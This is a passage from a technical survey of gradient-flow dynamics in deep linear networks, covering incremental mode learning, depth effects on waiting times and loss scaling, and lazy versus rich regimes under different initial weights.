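Reduced-rank regression finds the linear map with the smallest squared error among all maps of rank at most $k$. With whitened inputs, the solution keeps only the $k$ strongest modes, so the saddles in the table are the reduced-rank solutions for $k = 0$, 1 and 2. Gidel and colleagues proved that a two-layer network visits these solutions in order in the limit of vanishing initial weights. In the theorem's rescaled time, the loss in the running example is 10.5 until time 0.25, 2.5 until 0.5, 0.5 until 1, and 0 from then on.

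The theorem requires that the initial weights be aligned with the task, that all modes start at the same strength, and that the singular values differ. The input covariance may depart slightly from alignment with the task, but the permitted departure shrinks as $e^{-\delta^2\ln\delta}$, where $\delta = \frac{1}{2}\ln(1/a_0)$. At $a_0 = 0.001$ this expression is already about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Gidel and colleagues need this restriction because their bound on the resulting error grows with time as $e^{ct^2}$, for some constant $c$, and training takes longer when the initial weights are smaller. A real data set's departure is fixed, so the limit $a_0 \to 0$ covers the data set only if its departure is zero.

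The claim about reduced-rank solutions also needs a condition that Gidel and colleagues do not state. The network learns modes in order of $s$, but the best rank-$k$ fit keeps the modes with the largest $s^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the input variance. The two orders are the same for whitened inputs and for autoencoders. They differ in the earlier task with input variances 4 and 0.5. There, the network first learns the mode that lowers the loss less, so the solution where it first pauses is not the best rank-one fit.

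For gradient descent with finite steps, Gidel and colleagues prove the same sequence of steps under exact alignment, if the step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta < \frac{1}{2s_1}, \qquad \eta < \frac{2(s_k - s_{k+1})}{s_k^2}, \qquad \eta < \frac{s_k - s_{k+1}}{2s_{k+1}^2}$$

for every pair of neighbouring modes. In the running example the first condition is the strictest and allows any step size below 0.125. If the second singular value were 3.9 instead of 2, the last condition would lower the limit to about 0.0033, since large steps could blur two modes that grow at nearly the same rate. None of the limits depends on the length of training. General-purpose bounds on the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow do depend on it, which makes them useless here, where the training time goes to infinity.

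### Random initial weights

Without alignment, theorists have proved the first step of the staircase but not the whole of it. Li, Luo and Lyu (2021), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, compared gradient flow with a simple procedure that they call greedy low-rank learning. It builds up a symmetric matrix $W = UU^\top$ as follows:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
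2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one matrix lowers the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of the negative gradient with respect to $W$.
3. Add a small column in that direction to $U$, and run gradient descent until it stops.
4. If the loss can still fall, return to step 2.

Each round raises the rank by at most one. In a symmetric version of the running example, the first round would learn the mode with singular value 4, the second would add the mode with singular value 2, and the third would complete the map.

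Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights follows the first round, for any smooth convex loss on $W$. The top eigenvalue of the negative gradient at zero must be positive and larger than the second, and the initial matrix must contain a non-negligible share of the top direction. Random weights meet the second requirement because the early dynamics resemble power iteration, which finds a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix. The fastest-growing direction eventually dominates, whatever the starting mixture. Convergence can be slow. With top eigenvalues of 4 and 2, the proved error bound shrinks as the size of the initial matrix to the power 0.2, so making the initial matrix 1,000 times smaller improves the bound only fourfold.

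For later rounds, the result assumes that gradient flow arrives near the next saddle with a large enough component along the new top direction. It then leaves along that direction, as the greedy procedure does. Li and colleagues expect this assumption to hold in general but do not prove it. In their experiments on recovering a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from 30% of its entries, the path of gradient descent approached the greedy path as they reduced the size of the initial matrix from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-96}$. They used 20 random starts at each size.

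The greedy description also settled a dispute over an earlier conjecture that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a 4-by-4 matrix with missing entries. The smallest nuclear norm of any solution is 400, reached at rank 2, but gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights finds a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

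In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) obtain a similar result for networks of any depth, without assuming balanced weights. They draw all weights from a normal distribution, multiply them by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ go to zero. If the gradient at zero has a single largest singular value, the path out of the origin approaches that of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. They prove this with probability 1 for up to three layers, but only with probability at least 1/2 for deeper networks, because they cannot rule out that the weights get stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

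They conjecture that training then continues from saddle to saddle, with the rank rising each time, until it reaches a global minimum or the weights grow without limit. As evidence, they trained a four-layer network of width 100 to complete a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 and observed three plateaus. The approach to each new saddle remains unproved, since the escape from it depends on tiny components that survive from the previous stage. This gap does not exist for aligned weights and whitened inputs, because the exact solution gives the size of every component at every time.

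### The equation for a mode at depth $L$

For $L$ layers, suppose the weights are balanced and aligned, so that a mode has the same positive weight $w$ in every layer and its strength is $a = w^L$. Gradient flow multiplies the remaining error by the weights of the other $L-1$ layers:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{L-1}(s - a).$$

By the product rule, the rate of change of $a$ is a sum of $L$ equal terms, one per layer, and each is $w^{L-1}$ times $dw/dt$. This gives

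$$\frac{da}{dt} = L\,w^{2L-2}(s - a) = L\,a^{2 - 2/L}(s - a).$$

At $L = 1$ this is the one-layer equation, at $L = 2$ it is the logistic equation, and at $L = 3$ the growth factor is $3a^{4/3}$. The same result follows from a matrix equation that Cohen and Razin derive for balanced weights and any differentiable loss. For whitened inputs and squared loss, it reads

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} (WW^\top)^{\frac{j-1}{L}}\,(\Sigma_{yx} - W)\,(W^\top W)^{\frac{L-j}{L}} .$$

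If $W$ has the same singular vectors as $\Sigma_{yx}$, each of the $L$ terms contributes $a^{2-2/L}(s-a)$ to the mode. Cohen and Razin compare the outer factors to momentum because these factors speed up movement in directions where $W$ is already large.

### Waiting times

While a mode is small, $s - a$ is close to $s$ and each weight obeys $dw/dt \approx s\,w^{L-1}$. At depth 2 the weight grows exponentially, and the wait is about $\frac{1}{2s}\ln(1/a_0)$. At depth 3 the equation becomes $dw/dt \approx s\,w^2$, and its solution is

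$$\frac{1}{w(t)} = \frac{1}{w_0} - st ,$$

where $w_0$ is the initial weight. The weight hardly moves for most of the wait and then shoots up as $st$ approaches $1/w_0$. For any depth above 2, the same calculation gives a waiting time of about

$$\frac{w_0^{-(L-2)}}{(L-2)\,s} = \frac{a_0^{-(L-2)/L}}{(L-2)\,s} .$$

The wait therefore grows logarithmically with $1/a_0$ at depth 2 but as a power of $1/a_0$ at greater depth. In the running example, $a_0 = 0.001$ means $w_0 = 0.1$ at depth 3, and the three waits are about 2.5, 5 and 10. Solving the full equation shows that the modes reach half their final strength at 2.37, 4.66 and 9.14. Halfway through its wait, at $t = 1.25$, the strongest mode has only reached a strength of 0.008. It later rises from 10% to 90% of its final strength in 0.32 units of time, compared with 0.55 at depth 2.

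Escape is slower at depth 3 because the loss is flatter near the saddle. Setting all three weights of a missing mode to $\delta$ lowers the loss by about $s\delta^3$, which for small $\delta$ is far less than the $s\delta^2$ reduction at depth 2. At depth 2 every saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. At depth 3 and beyond, the loss has no curvature at the origin, and Jacot and colleagues note that its first $L-1$ derivatives vanish there. Wendin and Altafini show that the later saddles on a balanced path are also non-strict.

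How much depth lengthens the wait depends on whether the initial size of the product or of each layer is held fixed as layers are added. The table compares half-learning times for these two choices. In the first, every mode of the product starts at 0.001 at every depth. In the second, every layer starts at $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$ times the identity, as in the two-layer example, so the product starts smaller in deeper networks.

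| Depth | Product fixed: $s = 4$, 2, 1 | Layer weights fixed: $s = 4$, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04, 1.90, 3.45 | 1.04, 1.90, 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.37, 4.66, 9.14 | 7.77, 15.5, 30.8 |
| 4 | 3.92, 7.81, 15.5 | 125, 250, 500 |

If each layer's initial weight stays fixed as depth increases, the wait grows roughly exponentially, because the factor $w_0^{-(L-2)}$ rises about 32-fold with each added layer. If the product of the initial weights is fixed instead, each layer's initial weight increases with depth, and the predicted wait peaks at about $32/s$ near depth 11 before falling.

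### Depth and the overlap between components

A longer wait would not by itself separate the components better. The separation depends on how much a weaker mode grows while a stronger one is waiting. At depth 2, a mode with singular value $s_2$ has grown to roughly $a_0^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$ when the mode with singular value $s_1$ takes off, up to a constant factor. At greater depth it has grown only to about

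$$a_0\left(1 - \frac{s_2}{s_1}\right)^{-L/(L-2)} ,$$

which is a fixed multiple of its starting value. For singular values 4 and 2, the multiple is 8 at depth 3 and 4 at depth 4. When the strongest mode in the running example is half learned, the second has a strength of about 0.06 at depth 2 and 0.007 at depth 3. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$ the corresponding values are about 0.002 and 0.000008.

Arora and colleagues had already described this effect of depth in 2019. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, small initial weights speed up the growth of large singular values and slow the growth of small ones, and adding layers strengthens both effects. This follows from the matrix equation above, where the growth rate of any singular value $\sigma$ of the product contains the factor $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$, whether or not the singular vectors match the task. For singular values of 1 and 0.01,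 the ratio of these factors is 100 at depth 2 and about 464 at depth 3.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, worked out how small the initial weights must be for learning to be incremental, meaning that a stronger mode almost reaches its final strength before a weaker one has moved much. They studied a simplified network in which each input has its own chain of equal weights, and showed that a matrix version started from multiples of the identity obeys the same equations. Their loss includes a factor that cancels the $L$ in the equation for $da/dt$, which changes the unit of time but not the order of learning. At depth 2, the largest $a_0$ that allows incremental learning shrinks exponentially as the ratio of the two singular values approaches 1. At depth 3 or more, it shrinks only as a power of the difference between the ratio and 1.

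Separating two modes requires a much smaller $a_0$ at depth 2 than at depth 3. With singular values 4 and 2, the stronger mode reaches 90% of its final strength before the weaker one passes 10% only if $a_0$ is below about 0.0014 at depth 2 or about 0.03 at depth 3. With singular values 2.2 and 2, the limits are about $7 \times 10^{-21}$ and 0.00018. At these last two limits, the stronger mode takes about 11 units of time to take off at depth 2 and about 8 at depth 3, so the deeper network doesn't need a longer wait for the same separation.

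Incremental learning favours different kinds of simple solution in different architectures. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that diagonal networks like the one in Gissin and colleagues' toy model end with few nonzero weights, while fully connected linear networks end with a low rank.

For general convex losses, Li and colleagues extend the analysis of the first round of greedy learning to networks with three or more layers, all starting from the same multiple of the identity. Their theorem contains the same waiting time as the formula above. If a rank-one matrix fits the data, they also prove, under further technical assumptions, that the deep network comes within a distance proportional to $a_0$ of that matrix. For depth 2, they estimate a distance of at least order $a_0^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$. They expect a similar advantage from depth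 in later rounds, and their experiments support this. Most of the benefit comes from adding the third layer, since further layers change the constant but not the power of $a_0$.

### Depth and the rate at which the loss falls

For some tasks, the loss of a deeper linear network eventually falls faster, even though long pauses suggest that deep networks are slower to train. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae showed this in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (October 2026). They studied tasks with very many components, for which the loss follows a power law in time instead of a visible staircase.

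In their data model, the inputs are uncorrelated, and input number $i$ has variance proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The network has a single output, and the target gives input $i$ a weight proportional to $i^{-b}$. The task exponent

$$p = \frac{\alpha + 2b - 1}{\alpha}$$

describes how quickly the contributions to the loss shrink along the list of inputs. Watanabe and colleagues call a task difficult if $p$ is below 1, which happens when $b$ is below 1/2. A large part of the target then lies along inputs that hardly vary. For example, if the variances fall as $1/i^2$ and all target weights are equal, then $p = 0.5$. If the target weights fall as $1/i$ instead, then $p = 1.5$ and the task is easy.

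A network with one output has only one mode in the sense used so far, so it has only one kind of saddle to escape, where the product of its weight matrices is zero. The components are input directions within that mode. After escaping, the network learns them in order of variance, as a one-layer model does, but at a speed that depends on the size of its weights.

The product of the weight matrices is a single row, with norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$. When the layers are nearly balanced, each has a scale of $\lVert\theta\rVert^{1/L}$, and the other $L-1$ layers multiply the speed of learning by about $\lVert\theta\rVert^{2(L-1)/L}$. Watanabe and colleagues therefore define a rescaled time $\tau$ that runs faster by this factor. In rescaled time the loss falls as $\tau^{-p}$ at every depth, because by time $\tau$ the network has learned only the directions with variance above roughly $1/\tau$.

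Depth matters when one converts back to ordinary time. In a difficult task, the squared length $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ keeps growing as $\tau^{1-p}$, because the low-variance inputs need weights that add up to an ever longer row. The growing weights accelerate learning, and more layers amplify the acceleration:

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} \propto \tau^{(1-p)(L-1)/L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathcal{L} \propto t^{-pL/(1 + p(L-1))} .$$

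For $p = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.5 with one layer, 0.67 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.8 with four. It approaches 1 as depth increases. In an easy task, the length of the row levels off, so the speed becomes constant and the exponent is $p$ at every depth. At $p = 1$, depth changes only a logarithmic factor.

These exponents apply after the network escapes from the origin, with time counted from the end of the escape. The escape takes a time of order $\ln(1/w_0)$ at depth 2 and $w_0^{-(L-2)}$ at greater depth, the same dependence as in the waiting times above, except that $w_0$ now stands for the scale of the random initial weights. A deeper network can therefore escape later and still reach a lower loss. With $p = 0.5$, $w_0 = 0.01$ and all the unknown constants set to 1, the two-layer network escapes at about $t = 5$ and the three-layer network at $t = 100$, but the three-layer network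 has the lower loss from about $t = 217$ onward.

With initial weights of ordinary size, there is no long escape, but Watanabe and colleagues prove that the same exponents hold for difficult tasks, given enough inputs. Deeper networks need more inputs before the advantage shows, because the scale of each layer grows more slowly. With 8,192 inputs and $b = 0.2$, the predicted growth in each layer's scale is a factor of about 3.9 at depth 2 but only 2.0 at depth 4, ignoring constants. In simulations with $p = 0.4$, the measured exponents approached the predictions as the number of inputs rose, but more slowly in deeper networks.

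On a regression task built from the image collection CIFAR-5M, with an estimated $p$ of 0.478, deeper linear networks reduced the loss at a steeper rate, and the curves for different depths nearly coincided in rescaled time. ReLU networks showed a weaker version of the pattern on artificial tasks. The deeper ones reached a lower loss late in training at $p = 0.6$ but had no consistent advantage at $p = 1.4$.

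In an earlier analysis, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) predicted the same exponent at every depth. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a relation between weight growth and learning speed that holds for two layers but that Bordelon and Pehlevan also applied to deeper networks. They add that the two settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

The proved improvement is in gradient-flow time, not the number of training steps. Larger weights make the loss more sharply curved, so gradient descent needs smaller steps to stay stable. In the running example, the largest curvature at the solution is 8 at depth 2 and about 19 at depth 3, which limits the step size to 0.25 and 0.105 respectively. In a difficult task, the curvature keeps growing by the same factor that speeds up learning. If the step size has to shrink in proportion, the number of steps grows like $\tau$, and the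 loss falls as the number of steps to the power $-p$ at every depth. By this estimate, depth would reduce gradient-flow time on difficult tasks but would not improve the exponent at which the loss falls with the number of plain gradient descent steps.

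## Does the order survive other initial weights and correlated inputs?

The order survives small random initial weights, even though these are rarely aligned with the task. It can fail when a weak mode starts much larger than a stronger one, and it disappears when the weights are strongly unbalanced, because all modes then grow at almost the same relative rate. When the inputs are correlated, a network with small initial weights still learns the strongest mode of the input-output correlation matrix first, but the components it learns later can differ from that matrix's remaining modes.

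### Unequal starting strengths

A mode's half-learning time depends on its starting strength as well as its singular value. Suppose a mode with $s = 2$ starts at $a_0 = 10^{-6}$ and a mode with $s = 1$ starts at $a_0 = 0.01$. The first reaches half its final strength at time 3.63 and the second at 2.30, so the mode with the smaller singular value is learned first.

Wendin and Altafini give a counterexample in their 2025 survey, in which the order depends on the initial weights. All weight matrices are diagonal and balanced, so each mode follows its own equation and can start at any strength. The modes appear from strongest to weakest if they start at equal strength, but may appear in a different order if they don't.

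In a two-layer network, the weaker mode needs a large head start to be learned first. If the weaker mode starts at 0.01, the mode with $s = 2$ is learned later only if it starts below about 0.0002, a factor of 49 lower. If the weaker mode starts at $10^{-6}$, the factor rises to 500,000. The half-learning times depend on the logarithms of the starting strengths, so shrinking all the starting strengths in proportion eventually restores the order.

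With three layers and aligned weights, shrinking all the initial weights by the same factor does not help preserve the order. A mode takes a time of about $1/(w_0 s)$ to be learned, where $w_0$ is its initial weight in each layer. The mode with $s = 2$ is learned later than the mode with $s = 1$ whenever its $w_0$ is less than half as large, which means its starting strength is less than one eighth as large. This threshold of one eighth is the same for all small starting weights.

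Wendin and Altafini leave open whether learning near the origin is always sequential when the weights are not aligned with the task, so that the modes interact. Interaction may help keep learning sequential, because hidden units growing on a weaker mode in a three-layer network can turn towards a stronger one if the weights contain a small mixture of both and the wait is long enough. Aligned weights contain no such mixture. The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Jacot and colleagues cover the first component for random weights, but results for later components still depend on assumptions or conjectures.

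### Large or unbalanced weights

For a single mode with whitened inputs, the strength $a = w_2w_1$ obeys $da/dt = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - a)$. Gradient flow conserves the gap $\delta = w_2^2 - w_1^2$, and

$$(w_1^2 + w_2^2)^2 = (w_2^2 - w_1^2)^2 + 4w_1^2w_2^2 = \delta^2 + 4a^2 .$$

This gives one equation for the mode strength:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4a^2}\,(s - a).$$

At $\delta = 0$ and positive $a$, this is the logistic equation. When $\delta$ is much larger than $2s$, the square root stays close to $|\delta|$, and the mode obeys the equation of a one-layer model that runs $|\delta|$ times faster. In this lazy regime, the growth rate does not depend on the singular value.

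The table gives half-learning times for the running example, with every mode starting at $a_0 = 0.001$.

| Gap $\delta$ | $s = 4$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

At $\delta = 20$, all three modes reach half their final strength at time 0.035 or so, close to $\ln 2/20$. The initial product of the weights is as small as in the balanced case, but one layer starts with a weight of about 4.5 and the other with about 0.0002. A small initial output therefore does not guarantee sequential learning.

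Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, prove that the learning curves of aligned two-layer networks become S-shaped as the gap goes to zero and exponential as it goes to plus or minus infinity. The two layers also end up with different structures. At $\delta = 20$, the squared singular values of the output layer finish at 20.8, 20.2 and 20.0, so this layer hardly distinguishes the modes. Those of the input layer finish at 0.77, 0.20 and 0.05, roughly in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1. The input layer, whose weights are smaller, therefore reflects the structure of the task even when the network learns lazily.

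The shape of the network matters too. If the output layer has the large weights but there are more outputs than hidden units, its columns may not span the outputs that the task needs. In that case, training starts in the lazy regime and must later rotate the columns. Dominé and colleagues call this a delayed rich phase. The same can happen when the input layer has the large weights and there are more inputs than hidden units.

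If every mode in the running example starts at strength 20, with equal weights in the two layers, all three strengths fall quickly at first, with no plateau. They come within 1% of their final values at times 0.55, 1.13 and 2.28. The strongest mode still settles first because each mode's remaining error eventually shrinks at rate $2s$. With unbalanced weights at $\delta = 20$, by contrast, all three modes settle at about the same time.

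In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) show that networks with large balanced initial weights can learn fast, at a nearly exponential rate, and still form hidden representations that reflect the task. They compared three kinds of initial weights on a task with a hierarchy of living things. Networks with small random weights learned slowly and in steps, while those with large random or large balanced weights learned fast. The hidden representations matched the task's structure in all but the networks with large random weights. Fast learning alone therefore does not show that a network's hidden layer is lazy.

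Balanced weights stall a network that has already learned the opposite of its new task. A mode that starts at $a = -4$ with a target of 4 rises to zero and stops there. With a nonzero gap, it crosses zero at speed $|\delta| s$. Braun and colleagues found that the exact balanced solution gets stuck at zero, while numerical simulations escape after a long delay because rounding errors push them off the exact path.

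### How random weights align with the task

Small random weights start out unaligned, but the early dynamics align them. For a mode with singular vectors $u$ and $v$, let $p = W_1v$ be the hidden activity that the input direction $v$ produces, and let $q = W_2^\top u$ be the weights from the hidden units to the output direction $u$. The mode strength is the inner product $q \cdot p$.

While the product of the weight matrices is negligible, gradient flow gives

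$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx s\,q, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} \approx s\,p .$$

As with two scalar weights near a saddle, the sum grows and the difference dies out, so the two vectors soon become nearly equal. The mode strength is then

$$a(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert p_0 + q_0\rVert^2 e^{2st} .$$

A randomly initialized mode can start with a negative strength and still grow. It would stay at zero only if $p_0$ and $q_0$ cancelled exactly, which practically never happens with random weights.

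This formula also shows why random weights rarely reverse the order. If the hidden layer has $w$ units and every weight has variance $\sigma^2$, the effective starting strength $\frac{1}{4}\lVert p_0 + q_0\rVert^2$ averages $\sigma^2w/2$ for every mode. It varies between modes by about $\sqrt{2/w}$ of that average, which is 25% for 32 hidden units and 4.5% for 1,000. For the strongest mode in the running example, starting 25% lower would delay learning by only 0.04. A wide random layer therefore nearly satisfies the condition of equal starts.

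The unwanted links between modes also grow. The link from the input direction of one mode to the output direction of another grows as $e^{(s_1+s_2)t}$, more slowly than the stronger mode, which grows as $e^{2s_1t}$. The link is therefore comparatively small by the time the stronger mode becomes large. Braun and colleagues note that earlier work called this process silent alignment, because most of it happens before the loss changes noticeably.

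Modes compete for the same hidden units, and Saxe and colleagues describe this competition as a repulsive force that pushes the modes' hidden vectors towards perpendicular directions.

### Exact solutions without alignment

Fukumizu's 1998 solution for balanced two-layer networks does not require alignment. Fukumizu wrote gradient flow as a matrix Riccati equation, a differential equation with a quadratic term in the unknown matrix. The logistic equation is a one-dimensional example.

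The method stacks the weights into one matrix $Q$, with $W_1^\top$ above $W_2$, and follows $X = QQ^\top$. This matrix contains the product $W_2W_1$ as well as $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$. For whitened inputs and weights with $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \delta I$, it obeys

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = FX + XF - X^2, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} -\frac{\delta}{2}I & \Sigma_{yx}^\top \\ \Sigma_{yx} & \frac{\delta}{2}I \end{pmatrix}.$$

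The condition on the weights makes it possible to write the equation in terms of $X$ alone.

Braun and colleagues treated the balanced case, $\delta = 0$. One of their formulas is simple enough to use by hand. Let $P(t)$ be the product of the weights written in the singular directions of the task, so that its diagonal contains the mode strengths and its other entries contain the links between modes. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and initial weights $W_1 = AV^\top$ and $W_2 = UA^\top$ for any invertible $A$, the solution is

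$$P(t) = \left[e^{-St}P(0)^{-1}e^{-St} + (I - e^{-2St})S^{-1}\right]^{-1},$$

where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. If $P(0)$ is diagonal, this reduces to a separate logistic curve for each mode.

Take two modes with singular values 4 and 2, and start from

$$P(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.001 & 0.0005 \\ 0.0005 & 0.001 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The link between the modes starts at half the size of the initial mode strengths. The stronger mode still reaches half its final strength at $t = 1.04$, but the weaker mode does so at $t = 1.97$ instead of $1.90$. The link rises to about 0.14 at $t \approx 1.16$ and then disappears. Starting from a matrix 1,000 times smaller lowers this peak to about 0.025.

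The delay occurs because the two modes overlap in the hidden layer. Once the network has learned the stronger mode, the weaker mode can grow only from the part of its hidden vector perpendicular to the stronger mode's. This reduces its effective starting strength to $0.001 - 0.0005^2/0.001 = 0.00075$. Overlap of this kind helps explain why the networks that Saxe and colleagues started from random weights learned slightly later than the aligned formula predicts.

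Braun and colleagues' more general solution allows different numbers of inputs and outputs, but requires whitened inputs, balanced weights, an initial product of full rank and a further technical condition on how that product relates to the task. Dominé and colleagues drop the full-rank condition and allow any gap $\delta$, but require the number of hidden units to equal the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. Neither solution covers more than two layers.

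Dominé and colleagues argue that common random initializations approach the condition $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \delta I$ as networks become wide. Their proof shows that the variance of each entry of the left-hand side goes to zero when all the layers widen in proportion. This does not guarantee that the whole matrix is close to $\delta I$, because a large matrix with small random entries can still have large eigenvalues. For example, if $W_1$ is a large square matrix of independent normal entries with variance $1/w$, where $w$ is the width, the eigenvalues of $W_1W_1^\top$ spread from 0 to about 4. Subtracting this matrix from the corresponding one for an independent second layer does not remove the spread. A nonzero $\delta$ is also impossible when the hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output, because neither weight matrix then has enough rank.

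### Some modes learn lazily and others in sequence

Wide random networks need a different description. For one mode, or for several modes with perpendicular hidden vectors, gradient flow conserves

$$\delta^2 = \left(\lVert p\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2\right)^2 - 4(p\cdot q)^2 ,$$

and the mode strength again obeys $da/dt = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4a^2}\,(s-a)$. This $\delta$ can be large even when $p$ and $q$ have the same length, because vectors that point in different directions also contribute to it. In a wide random layer, both have squared length close to $\sigma^2w$ and are nearly perpendicular, so $\delta \approx 2\sigma^2w$.

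Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, derive a matrix version of this equation for random two-layer networks whose width $w$ is much larger than the numbers of inputs and outputs. For whitened inputs, it reads

$$\frac{dW}{dt} \approx \sqrt{WW^\top + \sigma^4w^2I}\,(\Sigma_{yx} - W) + (\Sigma_{yx} - W)\sqrt{W^\top W + \sigma^4w^2I} .$$

Each singular value of the product $W$ is lazy while it is well below the threshold $\sigma^2w$ and follows the balanced dynamics once it is well above it. A network can therefore be lazy in some modes and active in others at the same time. At the start, all singular values are of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{wd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and outputs, so they are below the threshold when $w$ is much larger than $d$.

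The initial lazy phase aligns the weights. Balanced weights with randomly signed mode strengths would leave about half the modes stuck at zero, as Tu and colleagues point out. In the lazy phase, every mode moves towards its target, whether it starts above or below zero. The modes with the largest singular values cross the threshold first, accelerate and finish while the weaker ones are still small.

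In the table's $\delta = 1$ row, the threshold is 0.5. The mode with $s = 4$ is above the threshold for most of its growth, while the mode with $s = 1$ reaches it only when half learned. The order is still visible, but the half-learning times differ by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.3. The modes are learned in a clear sequence only if $\sigma^2w$ is far below the singular values of the task. If it is far above the largest singular value, all the modes are learned lazily.

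This condition makes the fully lazy regime hard to reach for some tasks. Tu and colleagues require the entries of the initial product, whose variance is $\sigma^4w$, to stay small, which keeps $\sigma^2w$ below about $\sqrt{w}$. If the task has a few singular values of order $d$, the network can be fully lazy only when $w$ exceeds about $d^2$. If its singular values are of order $\sqrt{d}$, as in a typical full-rank task, a width of order $d$ is enough. So the same network can learn one task in sequence and another lazily.

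Tu and colleagues bound the error of their approximation at all times with high probability, but the bound is less informative for weak modes. Once the strongest mode is far above the threshold, the bound can allow an error of order $\sigma^2w$, the same order as the speed factor of a mode that is still lazy, so the theorem does not determine precisely when the weaker modes grow. In one simulation with a target of rank 5 plus noise, however, the five largest singular values accelerated as they crossed the threshold and converged before the rest, and gradient descent stayed close to the approximate equation throughout.

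Wendin and Altafini observed that a five-layer network with 11 inputs and 4 outputs typically learned the singular values one by one when its weights started near the origin. The singular vectors of neighbouring layers also aligned. The network converged orders of magnitude faster when its weights started far from the origin, but with no visible order or alignment.

### Wide networks with random weights and data

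The regime a network enters depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, studied networks of any depth in which the width, the number of inputs and the number of training examples all grow in fixed proportion. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets. It replaces the full set of weights with a smaller set of equations for averages over neurons, examples and time.

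The network's output is divided by $\gamma_0$, and a larger $\gamma_0$ makes the hidden layers change more during training. If $\gamma_0$ stays fixed as the network widens, wider networks learn faster and keep their nonlinear dynamics. If $\gamma_0$ shrinks as one over the square root of the width, the network approaches a lazy linear model, and widening it can slow training. Bordelon and Pehlevan reproduce both effects in simulations.

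Their analysis does not require balanced weights or exactly whitened training data. Dropping the whitening requirement matters because a finite sample from a white distribution is not white. With four times as many examples as input dimensions, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from about 0.25 to 2.25, although every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1.

The theory provides little information about the order of modes, however, because its main model has a single output and therefore only one mode. It describes how the network learns input directions with different variances within that mode. For wide networks on difficult tasks, where the loss of a lazy model falls as $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ below 1, Bordelon and Pehlevan predict that the loss falls as $t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}$. This matches an earlier result for two-layer networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan predict the same exponent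 for deeper networks, but Watanabe and colleagues disagree. The mean-field description is only approximate for such data, but it becomes accurate once the width and batch size reach about 16.

### Close or equal singular values

The order in which two modes are learned becomes less meaningful as their singular values approach each other. If the two values are equal, the data determine the plane that their singular vectors span but not the individual vectors. Rotating the input vectors by any angle within their plane, and the output vectors by the same angle within theirs, gives an equally valid pair of modes.

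In this case, the initial weights determine the directions in which the network learns. Suppose both singular values are 4 and the network starts from the matrix $P(0)$ above. Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 0.0015 and 0.0005. In the exact solution, each direction follows its own logistic curve, with half-learning times of 0.99 and 1.12. In the original coordinates, the link between the two modes peaks at 0.54 at $t \approx 1.05$. Scaling down the initial weights delays this peak but does not lower it, because its height depends only on the ratio of the two eigenvalues.

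Close but unequal singular values behave almost the same way. With singular values 2.2 and 2 and a starting strength of 0.001 for both modes, the half-learning times are 1.75 and 1.90, while each mode takes about one unit of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. Halving the stronger mode's starting strength is just enough to reverse the order.

Wendin and Altafini explain the same effect through the alignment between layers. Suppose the difference between $W_lW_l^\top$ and $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$. For two singular values $\varsigma_j$ and $\varsigma_k$ of a layer, let $\Theta_{jk}$ be the average squared overlap between the singular vector of one in layer $l$ and that of the other in layer $l+1$. Perfect alignment would make it zero. Approximately,

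$$2\,\Theta_{jk}\,(\varsigma_j^2 - \varsigma_k^2)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the overlap is at most 0.0008 if the squared singular values differ by 1, but it can be as large as 0.32 if they differ by 0.05. The vectors of two close singular values can therefore mix with each other while staying nearly perpendicular to the others.

Their simulations show this mixing. The layers approximately aligned when the task's singular values were 1.5 apart. When the values came in pairs only 0.1 apart, the layers moved towards alignment as the network learned the first member of each pair and away from it as it learned the second.

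### Correlated inputs

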